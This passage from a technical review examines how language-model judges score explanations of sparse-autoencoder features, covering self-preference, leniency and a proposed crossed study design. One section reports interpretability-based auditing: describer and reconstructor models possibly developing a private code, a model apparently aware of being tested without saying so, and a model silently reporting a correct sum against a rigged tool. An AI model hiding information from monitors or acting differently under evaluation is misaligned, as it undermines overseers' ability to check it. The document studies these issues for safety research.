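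independent ones. For repeated votes by a single Qwen3 model, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 on one set of comparisons, so five votes were worth little more than one. For MiniMax models it was between 0.664 and 0.706, which makes five votes worth about 1.3. High correlations are unsurprising when one model votes repeatedly, but juries that mixed families also did worse than independent judges would have.

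Five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only slightly, from 0.463 to 0.482, but independent votes would have lowered it to about 0.43, because the model is right less than half the time.

### What carries over to feature explanations

In all these studies, the judge's opinion is the score, so when GPT-5 passes its own faulty code, the code's score goes up. A scorer of feature explanations predicts activations instead, and when it wrongly answers yes, the score goes down. The blind spot that may have helped GPT-5's code would therefore not help an explanation, because a related scorer that shares the explainer's false belief about a feature will predict wrongly and the explanation will score badly. Purity scoring is an exception, because it treats the judge's ratings as the truth.

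A scorer's recognition of its own explanations also has little opportunity to affect the score. A scorer that favoured its own explanations might answer yes more often, but as with any lenient scorer, this would raise the score only on some tests.

It is harder to rule out that a related scorer does better because it understands the explainer's wording better or makes the same guesses. Suppose a feature is active on "mother", "father" and "sister" but not on "cousin", and the explainer describes it as "words for family members". A related scorer may read the phrase in the same narrow sense and predict that the feature is inactive on "cousin", while an unrelated scorer predicts that it is active. On a test with ten activating and ten non-activating snippets, two of which mention cousins, the related scorer could get all 20 right and the unrelated scorer 18. The same explanation would then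 score 1.00 with one and 0.90 with the other.

Whether the extra 0.10 is a bias depends on who reads the explanation. A person would probably include cousins, so for a person the explanation is less accurate than the higher score suggests. This gap would seldom appear in tests that draw non-activating snippets at random, because those snippets would rarely mention cousins. Guesses that the explainer and judge share about which activating snippets a vague phrase covers would affect ordinary tests more often.

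One earlier result suggests that wording alone has a limited effect. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the explanations in van der Ben and colleagues' study, Gemini Flash's detection scores stayed fairly stable. They would have changed more if Gemini strongly preferred its own phrasing. But a paraphrase keeps the explainer's choice of what to mention and omit, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of shared guesses.

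Measuring the full effect requires at least two model families, each both writing and scoring explanations. Paulo and colleagues published medians for Llama scoring Llama, Llama scoring Claude and Claude scoring Llama, but not for Claude scoring Claude. Without that fourth median, we can't calculate how much more Llama favours Llama's explanations over Claude's than Claude does.

None of these studies measures the same-family effect for feature explanations, and figures from other kinds of grading are a poor substitute. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so the effect may be smaller when a scorer predicts activations. If an effect did appear, having a model from a third family paraphrase every explanation could help show whether the advantage came from the wording, in which case it would disappear, or from what the explainer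 chose to say.

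## Rubric judges for models trained to describe internal activity

When a scorer predicts activations, anyone can check its answers, which limits how far its biases can affect the score. In much recent work, researchers train a model to take in another model's activations directly and describe them, then ask a rubric judge whether each description matches a reference label. This method lacks the same protection, so the score depends on how lenient the judge's instructions are and on who wrote the labels.

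### Leniency in the judge's instructions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. The explainer receives a question about what a feature means, with the feature's direction replacing one token, and no example snippets. Training rewards the explainer for reproducing the feature's label on Neuronpedia. The test used 1,550 features that were not in the training data.

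GPT-4.1-mini compares each description with the label on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the same or highly similar), which the researchers convert to scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The prompt includes the rule "If unsure between 4 and 5, choose 5", the opposite of the rule in van der Ben and colleagues' purity prompt. Every 4 that becomes a 5 gains 0.25, so

increase in the average = 0.25 × share of descriptions moved from 4 to 5

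If the rule moved 20% of the descriptions, it would add 5 points out of 100, nearly as much as the study's main gap between two explainers (5.9 points). An equal increase for both wouldn't change the gap, but an explainer with more near-misses gains more. If the rule moved 25% of one explainer's descriptions and 15% of the other's, the gap would shift by 2.5 points.

To check the judge, one person went through 100 pairs of test cases and said which description matched its label better. The judge had exactly the same preference in 64 pairs and the opposite one in 3. The reported agreement is higher, at 81.25%, because it includes partial credit for near-agreement. Li and colleagues chose preferences over ratings because people and the judge might have different baselines. Like a correlation between judges, this method can check how the judge ranks descriptions but can't detect leniency.

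The judge in *SAEVerbalizer* has even more generous instructions. The system adds a feature's direction to a middle layer of a Gemma 3 model, which then completes the sentence "The target concept is:". A Qwen model judges whether the completion matches the feature's Neuronpedia label. It is told to answer yes if either concept is a subset of the other or if the two have a strong direct association, and no only if they are "meaningfully unrelated". The best version, with 27 billion parameters, matched the labels of 56.1% of features in a sample with high-quality labels.

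One feature is consistently most active on the word "forever". Its label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the trained model's explanation is "forever". A yes seems fair here, although the explanation is more accurate than the label. But the same rule also allows a broad description to match a narrow feature, and taken literally, it would let "English words" match most labels. The judge doesn't accept everything, since the same Gemma model matched only 1.2% of the labels before training, but an untrained model may seldom name a plausible concept. Pairing each explanation with another feature's label, like Chen's test with shuffled explanations, would better show how often the judge accepts a plausible but wrong answer.

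The same Qwen model also selected the labels for training and testing. Its instructions for that job were strict and included being conservative about vague explanations and giving low scores to lists of unrelated meanings. Because the model was strict when selecting labels but lenient when grading against them, no single severity value could describe it.

### Labels written by one small model

A manual check in *SAEVerbalizer* supports filtering the labels. Of 200 random features, 155 had no coherent pattern in their strongest examples. Only 23 of the other 45 had an accurate label, which is 11.5% of the sample. Filtering removes many bad labels, but it also limits the test to features whose labels Qwen judged sensible, so the 56.1% is weak evidence about the rest of the SAE.

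Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked up the Neuronpedia labels of 140 features in Gemma 3 27B. They had chosen features that were active disproportionately often when the model was rating either good or bad summaries of news. Of these, 113 had labels, all written by a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and 111 of the labels were distinct. Most labels were about numbers, code or topics unrelated to judging text, even though the features helped to predict experts' ratings of the summaries. For fluency, a simple classifier using 42 of the features had an agreement of 0.558 with the experts, compared with −0.419 for Gemma's own scores.

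The labels may still accurately describe what each feature does in the web text where it was most active, because Flash-Lite wrote them from that text. They don't describe the feature's role in rating a summary. A model trained on these labels would learn to give the same kind of description, and a judge that compares its descriptions with the labels would mark them as correct.

A faulty label can raise or lower an explainer's score, depending on whether the fault is predictable. An isolated mistake lowers the score of any explainer that describes the feature correctly. For instance, one feature in Li and colleagues' data is active on phrases such as "rather than", but its label is about computational processes. The trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. A consistent fault can raise the score of an explainer that learns to copy it. If the label writer usually names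 a topic when the feature responds to one exact word, an explainer can learn to name topics too, while a person who named the word might lose marks.

Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that scored 0. They attributed 43.5% to poor labels, 11% to the judge and 18% to features too rarely active to describe, which left about 27% as clear mistakes by the explainer. They suggest the scores understate how good the explainer is, but a score of 0 can only be too low, so the sample could not include undeserved high scores. Checking descriptions that scored 1 would show how often the judge scored too high or the explainer had copied a faulty label.

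### Whether models explain themselves better

The main claim of Li and colleagues is that a model can learn to explain its own features better than another model can. They also scored the descriptions by simulation, where the labels don't serve as the answer key, and repeated this for whole activations instead of single features. The simulator had itself trained on Neuronpedia labels, however, so it may favour descriptions in their style. All scores are out of 100:

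| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Rubric judge | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random start | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned start | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |

The Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3 in simulation, slightly below the explainer trained on them, though the rubric judge would have given the labels 100 by definition.

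If a Llama model had been the judge, Llama's descriptions could have scored higher because of better knowledge of the features or because the judge preferred familiar wording, the effect that self-preference studies try to isolate. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, which belongs to neither family, so favouritism is a less likely explanation. An advantage that comes from better knowledge should also persist under other unrelated judges and disappear when the same explainer describes another model's features.

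Two further experiments allow this second comparison without any judge. In one, the explainer predicts how the target model's output changes when the researchers replace part of its activations. In the other, it predicts how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question changes when they remove a hint. A program checks whether the prediction matches exactly. These are the percentages correct:

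| Experiment | Target | Qwen3-8B explains | Llama-3.1-8B explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Replaced activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 63.8 |

In both experiments, each model explains itself better than the other model does. Averaging over the two targets cancels any general difference in skill between the explainers and leaves an advantage of (9.9 + 6.9) / 2 = 8.4 points in the first experiment and (25.3 + 7.1) / 2 = 16.2 points in the second. This advantage is stronger evidence than the rubric scores. But the second experiment may not require knowledge of internals, because an explainer built from the target could answer the question without the hint and report its own answer.

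For features, much of the target's advantage may come from receiving activations in a familiar format. Qwen and the 70B Llama model read the target's activations through an extra conversion layer, which by default started with random values. When Li and colleagues trained the layer beforehand to align the two models' activations, the 70B model's simulation score for features rose from 39.5 to 45.2, level with the target's own score. It remained well behind the target on whole activations. They did not align the layer beforehand for Qwen, so its gap with the target may overstate the benefit of self-explanation.

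Models closely related to the target can also have this advantage. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3-8B, which has very similar activations, did about as well as the target. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Halo in explanations of both ends

The agent in *From Input to Output* writes three descriptions of each feature: what activates it, which words it makes more likely, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and makes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely.

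Measurements constrain the first two descriptions. A model writes sentences that should or shouldn't activate the feature, and a program checks whether they do. For the output, the judge only has to decide which promoted and suppressed tokens the description covers. The rating of the connection relies more heavily on the judge's opinion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also writes the descriptions, rates it on this scale, where 4 is a pass:

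| Rating | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing supports a relation |
| 2 | The evidence contradicts the proposed relation |
| 3 | The relation is plausible but weakly grounded |
| 4 | Representative evidence from both ends supports a clear relation |
| 5 | The relation is specific and strongly supported, with no obvious contradictions |

The order of the two lowest ratings is questionable, since a contradicted relation seems worse than an unsupported one.

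The judge's ratings can show a halo effect because it reads all three descriptions together. A convincing account of what activates the feature could raise the rating of the connection, even if the connection is weak. The effect can also arise later, when a model classifies the two ends of each feature as equivalent, as a shift from one concept to a related one, or as a break with no established connection. This classifier receives the judge's rating and reasons, so its answer isn't independent of them.

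The published totals fit this concern. Of the 215 features whose input and output descriptions both passed, 15 failed on the connection, and the classifier's "break" category also contains 15. These may not be the same 15 features, and a feature with no real connection should fail the rating and count as a break even if the classifier never sees the rating. But because the classifier did see the ratings, its classification can't confirm them. Withholding the rating would prevent this influence, much as scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced halo in essay grading, measured by correlated residuals.

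The judge agreed with the two human raters on pass-or-fail decisions at least as often as the raters agreed with each other. Its rank correlations with their ratings were 0.809 and 0.777, compared with 0.865 between the two raters. However, both raters were authors of the paper and probably shared an idea of what a good connection looks like. They also read the same polished descriptions as the judge, and the polish could have raised all three sets of ratings.

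The 40 features were chosen to include low, middle and high scores, whereas most of the final scores are close to the pass mark. Across all 250 features, 80.0% passed every test. Raising the pass mark for the connection to 5 would have reduced this to 16.4%, while lowering it to 3 would have made no difference. The scores are probably close to the pass mark because the agent revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds and stops as soon as everything passes. A slightly stricter judge could therefore reverse many decisions, which may be why GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Pro less often than the human raters did.

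### What a reconstruction score certifies

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score descriptions without a rubric judge or reference labels. Their method, developed at Anthropic, trains two models together, both starting as copies of the target model. The describer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. The describer is rewarded for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor is trained to reconstruct activations more accurately from the describer's text.

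The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is an average over many examples. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high FVE means that the text gives this particular reconstructor most of the information it needs, but not that a person would get the same information from it. Because the two models train together, they could develop a private code, a risk OpenAI considered in 2023 for its separate explainer and simulator. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

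To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt for these summaries asks what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. This stage alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are short paragraphs with bold headings, and this style persists through later training. The researchers accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases. Text written by one model therefore influences these descriptions too, although it is no longer the reference answer used for grading.

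### Checks on whether the text is true

To look for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. This is good evidence against a code in the exact wording, but a code based on which topics the describer mentions could survive all three changes.

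Some claims in the descriptions are about the passage the target model was reading, so they are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted these claims and compared them with the passage. It found a substantial share to be false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction, measured by FVE, improved.

For a passage about Korean historical records, the describer named a specific chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. A false detail like this can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right subject. Deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences hold only on average, so they can't establish whether a particular claim is true. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims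 that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. These results don't measure the accuracy of claims about what the model believes or intends.

Editing the text provides a causal test. The reconstructor turns the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers push the target model's activation in the direction of the difference:

Δ = reconstruction(edited) − reconstruction(original)

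In a poem that Opus 4.6 planned to end with "rabbit", researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. The edits changed the rhyme about half the time, but they might just have made "mouse" more likely in any context.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description led to more odd answers than a random push did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

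### Use in auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to suggest hypotheses in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, then tested them by other means. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began answering in it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this.

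Rubric judges are also used to measure evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and had a grader check each description for signs of this suspicion. They flagged a transcript if the grader found signs in at least one description. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

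The grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 descriptions. Even so, a small error rate per description could have a large effect. If the grader wrongly flags a share e of descriptions, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a transcript with probability

1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰

This is 5% when e is 0.1%, and 39% when e is 1%. The method flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations, so e must have been very low there. e could be higher on exam questions, where the grader has to distinguish a description of the exam format from a suspicion of being tested.

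Rewriting the prompts to seem more realistic reduced the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested. But the rewriting also removed exam-like wording, which would have reduced false positives too. In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations. This shows that the describer can detect the idea when it is present, but it doesn't show how often the idea is present without the push. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

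The method also helped auditing agents find the cause of misbehaviour in a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, even without access to the model's training data. Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. An earlier rubric had given too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so the researchers added a clause accepting such evidence, then adjusted the rubric until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports. The clause may well be fair, but it favours agents that have tools for reading activations. The 22 reports also can't independently test the rubric, since they were used to tune it. Grading all the reports under both rubrics would show how much of the agents' success depends on the added clause.

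## A crossed design for separating features, explainers and scorers

A generous rubric, a familiar style and an easy feature can each raise an explanation's score, and most studies vary too few parts of their setup to tell which one did. Van der Ben and colleagues and Kim and colleagues each used a single scorer. Kim and colleagues also took existing GPT and Gemini explanations from Neuronpedia, where the two models had received different inputs, so a gap between the two explainers' scores could come from the inputs.

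The proposed design below would separate these sources. It combines existing methods but is not a published procedure, and the scores and variances in its worked examples are invented.

### The design step by step

1. Pick 200 features at random from one SAE, without first removing the ones that look hard to explain.
2. Pick two models from each of four developers. All eight write explanations and all eight score them.
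3. Give every explainer the same snippets and instructions. This produces 1,600 explanations.
4. For each feature, draw five new samples of ten activating and ten non-activating snippets. Every scorer applies every explanation to all five samples, which takes 64,000 scoring runs.
5. Repeat the scoring of one sample, to measure how much a scorer's answers change on identical material. This adds 12,800 runs.
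6. On one sample, replace each explanation with one that the same explainer wrote for a different feature. This adds another 12,800 runs.
7. For 40 of the features, ask people to do the scorers' task, using explanations from one model per developer.

The total is 89,600 runs. Sunkavalli's essay study needed more calls than that and cost about $460, so the model calls should be affordable, although prices depend on the models and snippet length. Finding enough people is harder. Someone who has already seen a feature's snippets can't fairly test a second explanation of it, so each person should see each feature only once. With two people per explanation, the design needs 6,400 human predictions. About 14 people could make them if each made 450, as the *C²R* annotators did.

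The service handling the calls could spoil the repeated runs by returning stored replies. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how finely benchmarks with AI judges can separate systems, found that this had happened for 99.8% of the repeated requests, which made the judges seem perfectly consistent. Anand also ran one judge through two providers. The difference between the two was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the disagreement between distinct current models, so a second provider doesn't count as a second scorer.

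### The combined model

For a particular explanation, scorer and sample of snippets, the model is

score = mean + feature + explainer + scorer + g · (same family) + (feature × explainer) + (feature × scorer) + (explainer × scorer) + sample + error

The feature term measures how easy a feature is to explain and predict, regardless of the explainer and scorer. The explainer term measures an explainer's average quality, and the scorer term measures a scorer's tendency to produce high scores. "Same family" is 1 when the explainer and scorer come from the same developer and 0 otherwise, so g is the average gain for same-developer pairs.

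The terms in brackets cover combinations. One explainer may be unusually good at explaining features for computer code (feature × explainer), and one scorer may be unusually bad at applying explanations of those features (feature × scorer). The explainer × scorer term covers any compatibility between the two models that remains after the family gain, for example because one developer trained its model on another's output. The sample term allows for a set of snippets that happens to be easy for every scorer.

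With two models per developer, the design can also split g into a gain when a model scores its own explanations and a gain when it scores those of the same developer's other model.

### Two explainers and two scorers

Suppose models A and B come from different developers, and each scores both sets of explanations:

| | Scorer A | Scorer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
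| Explainer B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.815 |

A study that used only scorer A would put explainer A ahead by 0.06. A study that used only scorer B would put explainer B ahead by 0.04. Averaged over both scorers, A leads by 0.01. The gain for related pairs is

g = (0.86 + 0.82)/2 − (0.80 + 0.78)/2 = 0.05

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by holding the writer fixed and changing the judge. The same comparison here gives a gain of 0.08 for explainer A and 0.02 for explainer B. These gains differ only because scorer A's scores are generally 0.03 higher. Awuni and colleagues avoided this problem because their judges chose between two answers, so each judge had the same number of wins to give out. Scorers of explanations have no fixed total to give out, so the analysis also has to subtract their leniency.

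### What two families cannot settle

The lead of 0.01 depends on the assumption that both families gain equally from a related scorer. Other divisions of the gain fit the four scores just as well:

| Gain for A's own pair | Gain for B's own pair | Explainer A's lead | Scorer A's extra leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

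Every row reproduces the data exactly. More features would make the four averages more precise but wouldn't help choose between the rows. Dropping the related pairs doesn't help either. The remaining scores are 0.78 for explainer A from scorer B and 0.80 for explainer B from scorer A, so each explainer has a different scorer and the comparison again depends on how lenient each scorer is.

Adding a third family gives nine pairs, six of them unrelated. Those six are enough to estimate the overall level, two differences between explainers and two differences between scorers. Each family's own gain is its related pair's score minus the score predicted from these estimates. For instance, if scorer C gave explainer A 0.75 and explainer B 0.79, the first row of the table would be correct.

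This holds only if scorer C is neutral. If its developer had trained it on B's output, C might favour B's explanations too. Three families leave only one degree of freedom for checking the fit, compared with five for four families.

### Why more models help more than more verdicts

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, fitted nearly the same statistical model to data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, five language models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between each description and one written by a person. Across 21,828 choices, a model picked its own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than its general tastes and the quality of the text predicted (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.4 points, so it provides good evidence against a large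 effect in that setting but only weak evidence about a small one.

The standard error of the gain shows what limits such a study:

SE(g) = √{[σ²(pair) + p(1 − p)/n] / (k − 1)}

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of verdicts for each pair of models, and p is the typical share of verdicts in favour. σ²(pair) is the variance between pairs that would remain with unlimited verdicts. Żatuchin estimated its square root at 0.037. With five models and 200 verdicts per pair, the chance of detecting a gain of 0.05 is 66%. Using 3,000 verdicts per pair increases that chance to 85%, while using eight models with 200 verdicts per pair increases it to 86%.

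If pairs of explainers and scorers vary as much, the gain of 0.05 in the two-family example has a standard error of at least 0.037, however many features the study includes. The 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.12.

Analyzing verdicts individually would hide this uncertainty. When Żatuchin treated every choice as separate evidence, the own-model gain was almost four standard errors above zero. That greatly overstated the certainty, because the averages for the pairs varied about four times as much as they would have if the choices were independent. Tests of g for feature explanations should likewise treat each pair of models as one observation, even though each pair supplies thousands of answers.

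Żatuchin instead tested the gain by reassigning which judge counts as "self" for each writer and counting how often a reassignment produced a gain at least as large as the real one. Three models have six possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. With four models it is 1/24, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The eight models in the proposed design allow p-values far below that threshold, although a test of the sibling gain would depend mostly on the four developers.

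### Favouritism or better communication

A gain of 0.05 could come from bias or from the scorer's better understanding of its relative's explanations.

Another experiment that Żatuchin reanalysed has a similar ambiguity. Four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model, and they favoured the passages they had written by 14.8 points. But a model's own passage repeats claims the model would make anyway, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for its own text from agreement with the claims.

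The shuffled explanations help with part of this because they are wrong whoever wrote them, like the answers Roytburg and colleagues used as a control. If scorer A accepts more snippets for shuffled explanations from its own family than for those from other families, by more than the other scorers' answers predict, it is responding to the family's style rather than to a correct description.

The human scorers also help, because they belong to no model family. Suppose they scored 0.79 with each explainer's explanations. They would then show neither scorer A's 0.06 lead for explainer A nor scorer B's 0.04 lead for explainer B.

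Human ratings are useful here only if they don't cancel out of the analysis. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges favored answers from their own model family, using answers from three models. It subtracted the human rating from each judge's rating, then subtracted the average result for judges outside the family. No family showed a clear preference, with estimates between −0.035 and 0.028 standard deviations. But if all the judges rated the same answers, the human rating cancels in the second subtraction. In that case, the result is evidence that related and unrelated judges agreed with each other, whatever the human ratings were.

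Paulo and Belrose's intruder test would be another check on the feature term, since it needs no explainer. The two should agree moderately at best, because human accuracy on the test had a correlation of only 0.50 with detection scores across their 56 features.

### Leniency and skill in yes-or-no answers

Balanced accuracy combines two kinds of answer that the Rasch version of the model keeps apart. For activating snippets, the log-odds of a correct answer are

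log[P(yes) / P(no)] = q⁺ − α⁺ + g⁺ · (same family)

and for non-activating snippets they are

log[P(no) / P(yes)] = q⁻ − α⁻ + g⁻ · (same family)

q⁺ and q⁻ are the contributions of the feature, explainer and snippet. They are separate because an explanation can be good at covering the right text and bad at excluding the wrong text. α⁺ and α⁻ are the scorer's tendencies to make mistakes on the two kinds of snippet. A lenient scorer has a low α⁺ and a high α⁻, while an unskilled one has high values of both.

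Here are three scorers that applied the same explanations:

| Scorer | Activating snippets accepted | Non-activating snippets rejected | Skill | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% (2.20 logits) | 60% (0.41) | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Strict | 60% (0.41) | 90% (2.20) | 1.30 | −0.90 |
| Weak | 60% (0.41) | 60% (0.41) | 0.41 | 0 |

Skill is the average of the two log-odds, and leniency is half the difference between them. A model based only on how often each scorer says yes would place the weak scorer midway between the lenient and strict ones and would not measure its lack of skill. If the test contained only activating snippets, the strict and weak scorers would be indistinguishable.

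The family gain splits the same way. Suppose an unrelated scorer gets 80% of both kinds right. If a related scorer has g⁺ = 0.3 and g⁻ = −0.3, it gets 84% and 75% right, so it answers yes more often without being more accurate overall. If both values are 0.3, it gets 84% of both kinds right, so it predicts better. Human scorers are still needed to test whether the same explanation would help people.

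Low skill can be mistaken for self-preference. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and each other's answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The weakest model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rated itself joint first, which the paper describes as consistent with self-preference. But Qwen gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02, and any judge that hardly distinguishes between models will seem generous to weak ones, including itself.

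Applying Żatuchin's formula for g to the published averages gives a gain of 0.68 points for the five models. Excluding the two weakest models, both as writers and as judges, reduces the gain to 0.26. More than half of the apparent favouritism may therefore come from differences in skill, although three models are too few for a firm estimate.

The Rasch equations only partly solve this problem because they assume that a scorer's α values are the same for good and bad explanations, whereas a weak scorer loses most on good ones. Estimating α⁺ and α⁻ separately for good and bad explanations would show how seriously this assumption is violated. When a scorer answers 20 snippets in one reply, one answer may also influence the next, so the standard errors should be clustered by reply.

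### Choosing the number of scorers and samples

Once the crossed study has estimated the variance components, a decision study can find a cheaper design for routine use. Suppose one explainer writes all the explanations, and the components are:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Feature (F) | 0.010 |
| Scorer (S) | 0.004 |
| Feature × scorer (FS) | 0.003 |
| Sample within feature, plus error (R) | 0.012 |

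With s scorers who all read the same m samples, the coefficients are

relative = F / (F + FS/s + R/m)

absolute = F / (F + S/s + FS/s + R/m)

With one scorer and one sample, the relative coefficient is 0.010 / 0.025 = 0.40 and the absolute one is 0.010 / 0.029 = 0.34. With three scorers and five samples, the relative coefficient rises to 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.001 + 0.0024) = 0.75, and the absolute one rises to 0.68.

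These formulas divide R by the number of samples, not the number of scoring runs. This assumes that a hard sample is hard for every scorer, so adding scorers doesn't average out the difficulty. To the extent that R is noise in individual replies, three scorers with five samples would do better than 0.75 and 0.68. The repeated runs in the full design would help show how much of R is such noise.

For the same 15 runs per feature, the choice of design matters:

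| Design | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer, 15 samples | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Three scorers, all reading the same 5 samples | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Three scorers, each reading 5 different samples | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| One scorer, unlimited samples | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The last row is a ceiling: with one scorer, more snippets can't raise the relative coefficient above F / (F + FS).

Anand measured the same kind of ceiling for benchmarks that compare AI systems. On MT-Bench questions with a general five-point rubric, a single judge drawn from a panel of nine could reach a reliability of at most 0.60. The ceiling was 0.80 for a judge drawn from only the six current models in that panel. Researchers therefore need to state which judges each of these coefficients covers. The ceiling also depended on the rubric. On matched material, using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised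 it from 0.62 to 0.80, at no extra cost per call.

Because the worked example has only one explainer, its feature component, F, includes how well that explainer happened to do on each feature. To measure how interpretable a feature is regardless of which explainer is used, a researcher should average over several explainers and count the feature × explainer component as error.

### Rotating scorers or using all of them

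The third design in that table rotates the scorers, so that each new sample goes to the next one in turn. Zhu and colleagues proposed this for benchmarks in general and compared it with two alternatives. In their set-up, a model gives several answers to each of n questions, and the researcher can afford B judge calls per question from a panel of K judges. Leaving out the variation between questions, the variance of the model's average score is

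all judges on each answer: [K · σ²(answer) + σ²(remainder)] / nB

one random judge per answer: [σ²(answer) + σ²(judge) + σ²(remainder)] / nB

rotating judges: [σ²(answer) + σ²(remainder)] / nB

If every judge scores every answer, their differences in severity cancel out, but they can score fewer answers in total. Assigning judges at random allows more answers, though some may get harsher judges by chance. Rotating the judges avoids both problems as long as the rotation is complete.

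Zhu and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing subsets from complete data for five models, which served both as judges and as the models under test. With five calls per question on MT-Bench, these were the results:

| Assignment | Rank correlation with full panel | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | 0.716 | 51.3% |
| Random judges | 0.955 | 32.8% |
| All five judges | 0.969 | 27.2% |
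| Rotating judges | 0.980 | 20.0% |

With 50 calls per question, rotation put the wrong model first in 0.2% of draws, while a single judge still did so in about half. On a mental health benchmark, a single judge was wrong in about 20% of draws and the other three methods were never wrong, so rotation had no advantage there over using all the judges.

"Wrong" here means different from the average of the same five judges. The experiment shows that rotation recovers the panel's average efficiently, but it does not test whether that average is right.

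Zhu and colleagues also allow a single call per question, with the judge changing from question to question. This rotation works for the average score of a whole SAE, because differences in leniency average out across its features. It would make a ranking of those features less reliable, because some would get a lenient scorer and others a strict one. In the worked example, the ranking's reliability would drop from 0.40 to 0.34. When features are ranked, every scorer should therefore score each one.

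Rotation also doesn't remove the gain g that an explainer gets from a scorer in its own family. If the panel has one scorer from company A and one from company B, each company's explainer is graded by a scorer from its own family half the time. If g is 0.05, this raises the explainer's average score by 0.025, while a third company's explainer gets no increase. A fair comparison needs either a scorer from every explainer's family or none from any of them.

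A sensible order would be to run the fully crossed design once to estimate the interactions and the family gain, then rotate the same scorers in routine use.

### Measurement error across a whole pipeline

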